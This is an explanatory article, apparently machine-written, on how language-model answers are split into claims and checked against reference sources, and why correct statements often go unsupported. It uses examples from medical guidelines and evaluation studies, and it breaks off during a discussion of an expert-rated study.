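# Checking model claims against reference sources, and what to make of correct statements that no source supports

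## What does it mean to check a statement against a source?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text whether or not its content is right. To judge how far to trust an answer, evaluators often compare it with a *reference*, a text or database they already trust as a standard. They break the answer into *claims*, single checkable statements such as "this drug can cause drowsiness", and look for each one in the reference. A *verifier*, now usually another language model, compares each claim with the relevant part of the reference and returns a verdict.

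That verdict describes how two pieces of text relate. Most readers of an evaluation want to know whether the answer is true, which is a separate question and sometimes leads to a different verdict.

References include knowledge bases and clinical practice guidelines. A knowledge base is an organized store of facts, such as a database or a curated set of documents. A clinical practice guideline is a document that recommends how to care for patients. Under the definition in the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of benefits and harms should inform those recommendations. A guideline can also be made into a knowledge base. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes turning four European heart guidelines into a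 knowledge base of 627 records that a program could search.

Searching matters because few verifiers read a whole guideline for every claim. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question, and the language model then uses them to write its answer. In the system that Masimov and colleagues built, the model first answers from memory, and a search then fetches five passages for each claim about the guideline. Either way, the reference actually used is a few passages rather than the whole guideline named in the write-up.

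### The three verdicts

Checking a sentence s against a document D has three possible outcomes, though papers label them differently. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) define them by entailment. The sentence is *supported* if D entails s, meaning that s must be true if everything in D is. It is *contradicted* if D entails that s is false. If D entails neither, the document is *silent*. Researchers who study natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, call these outcomes entailment, contradiction and neutral. *Unsupported* covers both contradiction and silence. It also covers claims that a reference backs only in part, such as the right dose for the wrong group of patients.

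A source can support a statement without containing the same words. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that answers a question about George Harrison's first solo album with "he was 25 years old". The encyclopedia paragraph behind the answer doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), which are both in the paragraph.

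Their paper also contains the most widely used formal test of support, called *attributable to identified sources*. The system must supply a set of passages P along with a statement s. The statement must be interpretable, so "he was 25 years old" qualifies only if the conversation makes clear who "he" is and what time is meant. An interpretable statement is attributable if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. If any part of an output fails the test, the annotators mark the whole output as not attributable.

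A person who says "according to the source, s" is not committed to the truth of s. For example, someone can agree that, according to the horoscope, Tuesday will be lucky, without believing it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are factual. They treat the source as given and leave its quality to a separate measurement.

The generic hearer is an idealization, and real annotators differ in what they know. Ding and colleagues give an example in which a news article reports that Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Annotators who follow golf will know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket and will call the summary supported, while others will find nothing about the Masters in that passage. Ding and colleagues label such sentences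 *out-dependent*, meaning that the document entails them only when combined with outside knowledge. Under the strict definition, the document neither supports nor contradicts them.

### Support and truth

A reference can also be wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test set of model-written summaries, gives the hypothetical example of a source passage containing the sentence "water has a smell". A model that writes "water is odorless" contradicts that source, but its statement is true.

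In one real case from medicine, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised in 2000 that infants at high risk of allergy avoid peanuts until 36 months of age. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* (Kusari, Han and Eichenfield, 2018) reports that this advice was based on expert consensus, not clinical evidence. A British trial later randomly assigned high-risk infants to eat or avoid peanut protein until age five. Among the 530 who had shown no skin reaction at the start, 13.7% of those assigned to avoid peanut developed an allergy to it, compared with 1.9% of those assigned to eat it. In 2017 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases advised instead that high-risk infants be tested and, if the results allow, start eating peanut as early as possible, ideally at four to six months.

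Two claims about water and two about peanuts are enough to fill every combination of truth and support.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Everyday: "Water is odorless", checked against a chemistry textbook. Clinical: "High-risk infants should start peanut at 4 to 6 months if tests allow", checked against the 2017 guideline. | Everyday: "Water is odorless", checked against a passage in which water has a smell. Clinical: "High-risk infants should start peanut at 4 to 6 months if tests allow", checked against the 2000 guideline. |
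| Incorrect | Everyday: "Water has a smell", checked against the passage with that error. Clinical: "High-risk infants should avoid peanut until age 3", checked against the 2000 guideline. | Everyday: "Water has a smell", checked against a chemistry textbook. Clinical: "High-risk infants should avoid peanut until age 3", checked against the 2017 guideline. |

An evaluation that measures only support will count the upper right cell (*correct but unsupported*) as failure and the lower left cell (*incorrect but supported*) as success. The upper right cell also includes the much more common case in which the reference doesn't mention the matter. For example, a guideline issued in 2010, between the two discussed above, offered no strategy for preventing peanut allergy because definitive studies were lacking, according to its 2017 successor, *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy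 in the United States*. The 2000 guideline would therefore have contradicted the advice to introduce peanuts early, the 2010 guideline would not have addressed it, and the 2017 guideline would have supported it, though infant biology presumably stayed the same.

The two guidelines define a high-risk infant differently. The 2000 guideline requires an allergic parent or sibling, while the 2017 guideline requires severe eczema or egg allergy. For a baby with eczema and no allergic relatives, a strict verifier could reasonably return *silent* for the 2000 guideline instead of *contradicted*.

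The table's rows also have a weakness, because "correct" means true by the best evidence available. An evaluator in 2001, with no trial to consult, would probably have put both peanut claims in the wrong row. Authoritative guidelines can also rest on limited evidence. The Institute of Medicine cites a 2006 study of practice bulletins for obstetricians, which found that only 29% of the recommendations were based on good and consistent scientific evidence. The other 71% aren't necessarily false, but a guideline can support a claim without our knowing that the claim is true.

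### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Much of the research on this subject uses the term "hallucination", which has meant both "not in the source" and "not true". Researchers in computer vision first used it almost as praise, for methods that fill in missing detail in an image, as Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in their *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. In machine translation it came to mean output unrelated to the sentence being translated. In work on summarization, it meant anything in a summary that the source document did not support. Then chatbots began answering questions without a source document, and the meaning shifted toward "false".

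Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) illustrate the conflict with a Sherlock Holmes example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, which also traces part of this history. A model receives a passage that places Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher may consider it true. Liu and colleagues therefore want every study to specify the "reference world" it judges against and the rule it applies when sources conflict.

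Hallucinations in the source-based sense have a standard division into two kinds. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. They call it *extrinsic* if the source can neither confirm nor refute it, as when a summary adds that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article does not mention China. The verdict is "contradicted" for an intrinsic hallucination and "silent" for an extrinsic one. Extrinsic hallucinations can be true, and Ji and colleagues grant that true ones may make a text more informative, though they report that most researchers treat them with caution.

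Papers define these terms differently. Bao and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for additions that are not factual, and call an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it and a reader would find it acceptable. If China had begun its trials, the sentence about them would be an extrinsic hallucination in one paper and probably a benign addition in theirs. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a claim is not automatically a hallucination when the reference leaves its truth unknown. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark built around real-world facts, a wrong answer counts as an error but not as a hallucination if the model is open about its uncertainty. A reported hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses and whether that definition depends on the claims being true or false.

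### Were the unfaithful summaries false?

For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four written by computer systems and one by the journalist. Three annotators checked every summary against its article and marked the words that the article did not support. For each system, between 73% and 79% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three had marked.

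The annotators then used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each of the 1,869 machine summaries with some unsupported content was true. About 7% were, with rates for the four systems ranging from 3.5% to 10.7%. The best system, BERTS2S, had learned from a large body of general text before it learned to summarize, and 7.8% of all its summaries were unsupported but true, compared with 2.6% for the worst system.

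These shares are probably low, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that every part of it was true. A sentence that adds the correct year of an election but gets the candidate's name wrong counts as false, so the correct year is not included in these shares.

By the same strict measure, 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries contained material that the article did not support, a rate in the middle of those for the four systems. The "summary" in this dataset is the opening sentence of the BBC story, and the body of a story often does not repeat information from the opening. Maynez and colleagues presumed these sentences to be true and left them out of the second task. A score for support alone could not have distinguished the journalists' summaries from those of systems whose additions were mostly wrong.

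The proportions are different for newer models. Ding and colleagues labeled 2,044 sentences from summaries by more recent systems and found that about 15% were contradicted or fabricated and another 9% were out-dependent, like the sentence about the Masters. So roughly three in eight of the sentences that the document alone did not support were true. The rise from 7% doesn't show a clear trend, because one study judged whole summaries and the other judged single sentences, and some out-dependent sentences need only a small step beyond the text. Still, for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, 6% of sentences were unfaithful, and 16% either needed outside knowledge or had more than one reading. An unsupported sentence from a model like that may well be more likely to be true than false.

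### Measuring agreement and error

All these numbers rest on people or programs agreeing about labels, and some agreement comes by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it. If p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) works through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces. They both call the same 6 abnormal and the same 11 normal, so they agree on 17, or 85%. The first doctor calls 30% of the traces abnormal overall and the second 45%. By chance, they would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the traces. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. On a common scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher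 almost perfect.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when most claims get the same verdict. Suppose a careful rater finds 95 of 100 claims supported, and a lazy one marks all 100 as supported without reading them. They agree on 95% of the claims, but kappa is zero.

Maynez and colleagues measured agreement among three raters with Fleiss's kappa, a related statistic. Kappa was 0.88 to 0.91 on whether a summary was true, but only 0.67 to 0.73 on which words the article failed to support. The gap is partly because sorting every word into three classes is harder than making one true-or-false call, but judging support was still not easy or mechanical.

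Precision and recall measure how well a verifier finds unsupported claims. Suppose the guideline fails to support 25 of 100 claims. The verifier flags 20 claims, and 15 of those flags are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 15 of 20, or 75%. Recall is the share of the unsupported claims that the verifier caught, 15 of 25, or 60%. A verifier can do well on one and badly on the other. When Ding and colleagues tested the model DeepSeek-V3 as a detector of unfaithful sentences, its precision was 90.1% and its recall 21.3%, so its flags were usually right, but it missed almost four-fifths of the unfaithful sentences.

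Both figures depend on whether the verifier is supposed to find unsupported claims or false ones. Suppose that 5 of the 15 rightly flagged claims are true but concern points the guideline doesn't cover, and that the 5 wrongly flagged claims are also true. The verifier's precision is still 75% for unsupported claims, but it is 50% for false claims, since only 10 of the 20 flagged claims are false.

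## How is an answer split into claims and checked?

Most systems split an answer into claims, drop those that can't be checked, retrieve evidence for the rest, give each one a verdict, and combine the verdicts into a score. The verifier, which gives the verdicts, works only with the claims and passages that other programs have already selected. A correct claim can fail at any step, for example because the splitting garbled it or the search missed the right page, even when the reference contains enough to support it.

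### From FActScore to VeriScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave the pipeline its current form. It proposed scoring a text by the share of its *atomic facts* that a chosen source supports. An atomic fact is a short sentence with one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

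Min and colleagues asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into facts, starting from a list drafted by a language model, and a second group checked every relevant fact against English Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version. It fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the fact is true.

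The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates these assumptions. They hold fairly well for biographies and Wikipedia, but all three are harder to meet in medicine. For example, the score counts a remark about a tablet's color as much as a warning about a fatal dose, and two medical societies can publish conflicting guidelines for the same patient.

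FActScore has only two labels for relevant facts, so a claim the source doesn't mention counts against the model just as a contradicted one does. Sometimes this is reasonable. If an actor's page lists her films but not a famous one, she probably wasn't in it. But Min and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan gave money to charity, which his page could easily omit even if it were true. When they searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported facts about little-known people, they found support for 3. One was the title of a memoir that Google Books lists and Wikipedia left out.

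In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in a method called SAFE. This gave them far more sources to check against, but each claim now had to make sense alone. FActScore could leave a claim as "His notable film credits include The Game" because it searched only one man's page. A web search for that sentence would not show who "his" refers to. SAFE therefore uses a language model to replace pronouns and vague references in each claim. It also has the model discard claims irrelevant to the question.

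Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that the second of these steps removes some relevant claims. When they ran SAFE on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and 58% of those removed were relevant. One of these, from an answer to a question about beautiful castles, was that a castle in Sicily dated from 1232 to 1239. Five texts is a small sample, but claims removed at this step never reach a verifier, so the mistake would not show up in the verdicts.

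VeriScore extracts only *verifiable* claims as it splits an answer. Each claim describes a single event or state, with any details of time, place or condition needed to identify it. It skips opinions, fiction and advice. The model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names. Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

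Raters complained, among other things, that SAFE split answers into claims that were too small. From a passage about Longwood House, it produced separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If Wikipedia confirms the museum's reputation, the answer gets several points for one fact.

Splitting a sentence too finely can also lose its point. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that one led to the other. Much of medicine concerns links like this, such as whether a drug caused a rash or a treatment prevented a stroke. Keeping the link makes the claim longer and harder to support, but without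 it the verifier checks an easier claim than the one the answer made.

### Finding the evidence

When the reference is a guideline or another long text, a program has to pick the passages that the verifier will read. Word matching, commonly done with a formula called BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, usually giving rare words more weight. Word matching works well for drug names and doses, but can miss a passage about "anticoagulants" when the claim says "blood thinners". Embeddings address this by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the claim's.

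The two can also work together. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, rank each sentence i in a source by

R_i = αS_i + (1 − α)B_i,

where S_i is its embedding score, B_i is its BM25 score, and α sets the balance. On 166 test claims, word matching alone put at least one relevant sentence in the top five for 92.8% of claims, embeddings did so for 93.4%, and the mixture they chose, with α = 0.9, for 94.0%. Min and colleagues also found that the choice of search method made almost no difference. In both studies, though, the program searched a small amount of text, a research abstract in one and a single Wikipedia page in the other. A guideline of a hundred pages is probably harder.

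Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues then gave every verifier the same top five sentences, so any difference between verdicts must come from the verifiers. But if those five leave out a relevant sentence, no verifier sees it, and they can all agree that there isn't enough evidence for a claim that the full source supports.

The search query also affects what evidence is found. VeriScore searches Google for the claim itself. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) checked encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. It searched only for the name of each article's subject, so that the article's wording couldn't influence the evidence. Searching for the whole claim is more likely to find an obscure detail, but it may also favor pages that repeat the claim.

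VeriScore uses only the titles, links and short extracts of up to ten Google search results. One claim it checked was that Google Angular, a software framework, supports a technique called dependency injection. The extracts did not mention that Google maintains Angular, but a notice at the bottom of the web page did. Song and colleagues opened the full pages for 15 claims with inconclusive evidence, but the pages confirmed only this one.

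Some evaluations avoid searching by storing a guideline as separate records. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, each with its clinical context, recommended action and strength. They generated each test conversation from one recommendation, so they knew in advance which record applied. This works for a test built around the guideline, but a real patient's question doesn't come with the right record attached.

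### Looking up a patient record

Checking a claim against a database requires a query instead of a search for similar text. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checks claims about intensive-care patients against tables of vital signs, laboratory results and medications. If the claim is that a patient received a vasodilator (a drug that widens blood vessels) at least twice, the record might list the vasodilator nitroprusside without using the word "vasodilator".

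DOSSIER first tags the medical terms in the claim with codes from the Unified Medical Language System, a shared vocabulary that can give different names for the same thing one code. A language model then turns the tagged claim into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The model receives the tables' column headings but no patient data. The query runs on the hospital's own machine and searches the patient's tables and a *knowledge graph* of 7.3 million links between medical concepts, such as "warfarin is a blood thinner". These links come from the abstracts of published papers.

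DOSSIER treats the rows that the query returns as evidence and compares their number with the number the claim requires. The example is true if there are two or more recorded doses of a vasodilator and false if there is only one. Oddly, if there are none, the verdict is "not enough information" rather than false, because staff may have given a drug without recording it.

A query that fails to run also produces "not enough information", so a programming error can look like a gap in the patient's record. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 wrong verdicts and found that in 34% the tagging step missed a term. For example, it tagged "Penicillin-containing product" as an allergy to penicillin. In another 10%, the vocabulary had several codes for nearly the same thing. The tables listed "normal saline" under one code, the query searched for "sodium chloride solution" under another, and the knowledge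 graph didn't connect them.

Together, the tags and the graph still raised accuracy from 55.0% to 75.1% on claims that required two tables and outside medical knowledge. But Zhang and colleagues generated their 4,250 claims by filling in 20 templates, and real answers are less regular. When a language model reworded 500 of the claims, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.8%.

### Kinds of verifier

Once the system has a claim and some passages, it can compare them using an *entailment model*, a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts. For each pair, the model estimates the probabilities that one text entails, contradicts or is neutral toward the other. Such models usually learn from single sentences and struggle when the evidence spans several. For example, if a guideline names a drug in one sentence and gives the age limit in the next, a claim about both may follow only from the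 two sentences together.

The evaluator also needs a rule for combining the results. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues added up the probabilities of entailment and contradiction across the five sentences, giving more weight to the most relevant, and ignored the neutral probability. This kept four irrelevant sentences from outweighing one that clearly supported the claim. But for one claim, the model put 97% of its weighted probability on neutral and slightly more of the remaining 3% on entailment than on contradiction, so the system returned "Support" when the correct label was "Not Enough Evidence".

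Most recent systems instead use a general language model as a judge. Its prompt contains the claim, the passages and instructions, and the model can combine information from several sentences. It may also rely on what it learned in training. Min and colleagues' judge marked a claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as supported, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. An instruction to use only the supplied text can reduce this problem, but a cautious judge can then reject claims that the text does support. One such judge rejected 33.7% of supported claims in a test by Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues.

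Exact quote matching is much simpler. The system must copy the words that support a claim, and an ordinary program searches for the same string in the reference. This catches invented quotations without any judgment about meaning. It doesn't check whether a genuine quotation supports the claim, and a stray hyphen or line break can make a genuine quotation fail the match. It is therefore more useful alongside an entailment model or a judge than as a replacement for either.

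Evaluators must also decide how many verdicts to allow. Song and colleagues define three. A claim is supported if at least one search result backs every part and none contradicts any part. It is contradicted if some result contradicts a part and none supports that part. It is inconclusive if no result addresses a part, or if some results support a part and others contradict it. Their annotators applied these rules to 320 claims and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive.

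Because there were so few contradictions, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into "unsupported" for the rest of their experiments. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, also reports only supported and unsupported claims. Using two labels simplifies the verifier's task, but readers may take "unsupported" to mean "wrong", and there was direct evidence of that in only 9 of the 144 cases.

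### Why medical answers needed a different split

Researchers developed these methods on biographies and encyclopedic questions, where a sentence is usually either true or false as it stands, but medical advice often depends on a condition. *MedScore* (Huang and colleagues, 2025 preprint) shows FActScore's method splitting a sentence that says a doctor may suggest a specialist if a patient's tests are rare or uncommon. The resulting claims include "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The original sentence didn't say that the tests were rare, and the claim about the specialist leaves out the condition.

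VeriScore avoids most such errors but leaves out too much, probably in part because it skips advice. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) tested it on replies to 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer patients. A language model had rewritten the doctors' replies in the style of a chatbot, with instructions to keep their recommendations the same. VeriScore found no claims in 44 of these replies, although nearly all of them presumably contained some medical information.

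MedScore gives a language model a list of errors to avoid and ten worked examples. The model must keep conditions, replace vague references, leave out remarks such as "I spoke to your doctor", and turn instructions into statements. For example, "Take ibuprofen for pain" becomes "ibuprofen is helpful for pain", which is easier to find in a textbook but is a weaker claim. Ibuprofen can help with pain and still be the wrong drug for a patient with kidney disease, so this rewriting may allow some bad advice to pass the check.

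Two annotators examined the claims that each method produced from ten of the replies. They judged 36 of FActScore's 212 claims valid (17%), 22 of VeriScore's 24 (92%) and 64 of MedScore's 86 (74%). MedScore produced almost three times as many valid claims as VeriScore, but also more invalid ones. The sample is small, and the annotators used the same list of errors that Huang and colleagues had built into MedScore's instructions, which probably favors MedScore.

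The method greatly affected the scores. Huang and colleagues checked all 300 replies in several ways, and the table gives the average share of claims that the verifier marked as true.

| What the verifier relied on | FActScore's claims | VeriScore's claims | MedScore's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32.0% | 81.9% | 76.5% |
| Mistral Small 3's own knowledge | 46.1% | 77.2% | 78.1% |
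| OpenBioLLM's own knowledge | 84.3% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| The doctor's original reply | 80.9% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Ten passages from medical literature | 50.0% | 68.2% | 70.1% |

The same replies score from 32% to 96%. Much of the variation across each row comes from invalid claims, such as a statement that someone spoke to a patient's doctor, which no medical text can confirm. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, gave all three sets high scores, partly because it marked many of the invalid claims as true. The scores of about 95% against the doctors' replies mainly reflect how closely the chatbot versions followed the originals.

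The fall to 70% against medical literature is more relevant to correct but unsupported claims. Huang and colleagues report that the verifier rejected true claims mainly because evidence was missing. In one case, a doctor told a massage therapist that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks away from demanding physical work after removal of a wrist ganglion cyst. The verifier labeled the claim "False" because the passage it had retrieved gave no general recommendation. A verifier with a third label could have reported that the reference did not address the claim.

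Retrieving more text raised the score without any change to the replies. MedScore's score was 66.9% with five passages per claim, 70.1% with ten and 72.8% with 25, while the run time grew from 54 minutes to 144. But more text isn't always better. Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from the collection after searches returned the plots of medical films and television shows.

Poor splitting can also cause a claim to be wrongly counted as supported. If a claim loses its condition, it may become so general that many passages support it. For example, almost any source would support "A specialist can help", whether or not this patient needs one.

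### Turning verdicts into a score

Let N be the number of claims that reach the verifier, with s supported, r contradicted and u silent, so that s + r + u = N. Saeed and Razniewski define four measures:

- true rate = s/N
- false rate = r/N
- unverifiable rate = u/N
- precision = s/(s + r)

The first three always add up to 100%. Precision leaves out the claims that the reference doesn't settle and gives the percentage of the remaining claims that it supports. Precision here measures the answer, not the verifier.

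Suppose a chatbot answers a patient's question about metformin, a common diabetes drug, and the evaluator checks ten claims against a short, hypothetical guideline.

| Verdict | Claims in the answer |
|---|---|
| Supported (6) | Metformin treats type 2 diabetes. It lowers blood sugar. It can cause diarrhea. Taking it with food reduces stomach upset. Doctors should check kidney function before prescribing it. It rarely causes low blood sugar when taken alone. |
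| Contradicted (1) | It is safe at any level of kidney function. |
| Silent (3) | It can leave a metallic taste. Long-term use can lower vitamin B12. Its history goes back to a plant used in folk medicine. |

The true rate is 6/10, or 60%. The false rate is 10%, the unverifiable rate is 30%, and precision is 6/7, or about 86%. All three unverifiable claims are correct, so 90% of the claims are correct, but the evaluator can't know that from the guideline. If the guideline and the verdicts are right, the share of correct claims is between s/N and (s + u)/N, or between 60% and 90% here.

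The figures also depend on the earlier steps. If a filter drops the claims about taste and folk medicine as unimportant, the true rate rises to 6/8, or 75%, and precision stays at 86%. If the splitter divides the error about kidneys into one claim about mild kidney disease and one about severe kidney disease, and the guideline contradicts only the second, the false rate falls slightly because there are now eleven claims, even though the patient would have received the same dangerous advice.

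The gap between true rate and precision can be much wider in practice. When Saeed and Razniewski checked articles written by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, against Wikipedia, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% contradicted and 30.5% unverifiable. Those averages imply a precision of about 98%. A two-label scheme would have marked almost a third of the claims as unsupported, without showing that Wikipedia contradicted only 1.2% of all claims. However, the verifier received at most ten claims per article, so much of a long article may have gone unchecked.

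None of these four measures penalizes an answer for leaving things out, so a chatbot could score 100% by making one safe statement. VeriScore therefore takes the harmonic mean of s/N and the answer's coverage, which is s/K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under test. The harmonic mean is an average that stays low if either value is low. If K were 8, the metformin answer would have coverage of 6/8 and a combined score of about 67%. The combined score favors longer answers, sometimes wrongly. On one set of short questions, GPT-4o had a larger share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%) but a lower final score, partly because its answers were shorter.

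Papers even define "precision" differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the word for s/N, which Saeed and Razniewski call the true rate. The metformin answer has a precision of 60% under that definition and 86% under Saeed and Razniewski's.

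## How often are correct statements left unsupported?

To count correct but unsupported statements, researchers need to label each statement for both truth and support. Few studies do both. Most measure only support, which gives an upper limit. If a reference supports 70% of the claims in an answer, anywhere from zero to 30% of the claims could be correct but unsupported.

### Judging clinical trials

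Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, collected both labels for risk-of-bias judgments about medical trials. These are judgments about whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its results. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has a standard tool for making them called RoB 2. The tool consists of questions in five domains, including how the researchers assigned participants to treatments and how much outcome data is missing.

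The trials came from a 2023 Cochrane review of programs to prevent mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries. Two human reviewers had assessed each trial independently and settled their differences by discussion. Liang and colleagues used the 97 of 113 trials that had complete assessments and available reports. They gave each report to three OpenAI models (GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5), which answered the RoB 2 questions and briefly explained each answer. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reviewers'.

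To check support, a program cut each report into overlapping chunks of 1,400 characters. It then used BM25 to find the five chunks that best matched the question, the model's answer and the model's explanation combined. GPT-5 read those chunks and returned one of four verdicts: supported, contradicted, not found or out of scope.

In the abstract, accuracy is 90–98% and support is only 60–65%. The detailed results show lower accuracy in two of the five domains, missing data and the measurement of outcomes, where the models matched the reviewers only 78–83% of the time. Even in those two domains, accuracy was 11 to 26 points higher than support.

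### Turning two percentages into a range

The published tables give the share of answers that were correct and the share that were supported, but not the share that were both. Those two figures still set a minimum and a maximum for how many answers were correct but unsupported. For example, if 94 of 100 answers are correct and the trial reports support 60, at least 34 correct answers lack support, even if all 60 supported answers are correct. The maximum is 40, because only 40 answers lack support.

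In general, if A is the share of correct answers and S the share of supported ones, then

max(0, A − S) ≤ correct but unsupported ≤ min(A, 1 − S).

In domain 2, which covers departures from the planned treatment, 93.7% of GPT-5's answers were correct. The share that were supported was 33.9 points lower, at 59.8%. Between 33.9% and 40.2% of the answers were therefore correct but unsupported. The figure is 33.9% if all the wrong answers were unsupported, and 40.2% if they were all supported.

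The same calculation for GPT-5's other answers gives these ranges, rounded from the published figures.

| What GPT-5 judged | Correct | Supported | Correct but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization (domain 1) | 97.6% | 81.2% | 16.5–18.8% |
| Departures from planned treatment (domain 2) | 93.7% | 59.8% | 33.9–40.2% |
| Missing outcome data (domain 3) | 81.3% | 57.5% | 23.8–42.5% |
| Measurement of the outcome (domain 4) | 79.8% | 67.0% | 12.7–33.0% |
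| Selective reporting of results (domain 5) | 94.7% | 61.5% | 33.2–38.5% |
| Overall risk of bias | 100.0% | 62.6% | 37.4% |

The range narrows as accuracy rises. GPT-5 reached the same overall conclusion as the reviewers every time, so every unsupported conclusion was also correct, and the range narrows to a single value, 37.4%. The ends of each range could be off by a point or two, because Liang and colleagues' separate chart of support by domain shows 78–80% for domain 1, while the gaps imply 79–82%.

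A bigger uncertainty is what counts as correct. RoB 2 has graded answers such as "yes", "probably yes" and "probably no", and the accuracy figures above merge these grades into two. If an answer has to match the reviewers' exact grade, GPT-5's accuracy in domain 2 falls to 54.2%. This is lower than the share of its answers that were supported, so the lower limit on correct but unsupported answers drops to zero. For the overall conclusions, GPT-5 gave the reviewers' exact grade 91.0% of the time, so at least 28.4% of its conclusions were still correct but unsupported.

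"Unsupported" here also means only that GPT-5 didn't find support in five chunks, or at most 7,000 characters, and a trial report is usually several times longer. When Liang and colleagues reran the check with one, three and five chunks, support rose with each increase for all eight of the review's topics. They tried no more than five, so some answers would probably have passed with more. They concede that poor retrieval may explain some of the unsupported verdicts.

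The two labels also cover slightly different things. The reviewers' assessments determine whether an answer is correct, but the support check also covers the model's explanation. A correct answer with one invented detail in its explanation could therefore count as correct but unsupported. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, so it judged its own responses. It got the highest average support score (64.3%), but the other two models were close behind, so any bias toward its own responses was probably small.

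A further experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests that model weakness is not the only cause of the gap between accuracy and support. They had GPT-5 redo the assessments with its reasoning set to the minimum. Across all questions, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 77.7% and support from 65.5% to 55.9%, so the gap narrowed only slightly, from 24.0 to 21.8 percentage points. For GPT-5 at its normal setting, these figures mean that between 24.0% and 34.5% of all its answers were correct but unsupported.

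### Experts who rated both

Liang and colleagues used a program to decide what was supported, but an older study, *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), used human experts. It recruited 484 people with formal education and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields, and asked them for questions from their professional lives. Six systems, all based on GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing Chat, answered with citations. The experts then rated the answers to their own questions sentence by sentence, judging whether every word was correct and whether the cited evidence fully supported the sentence.

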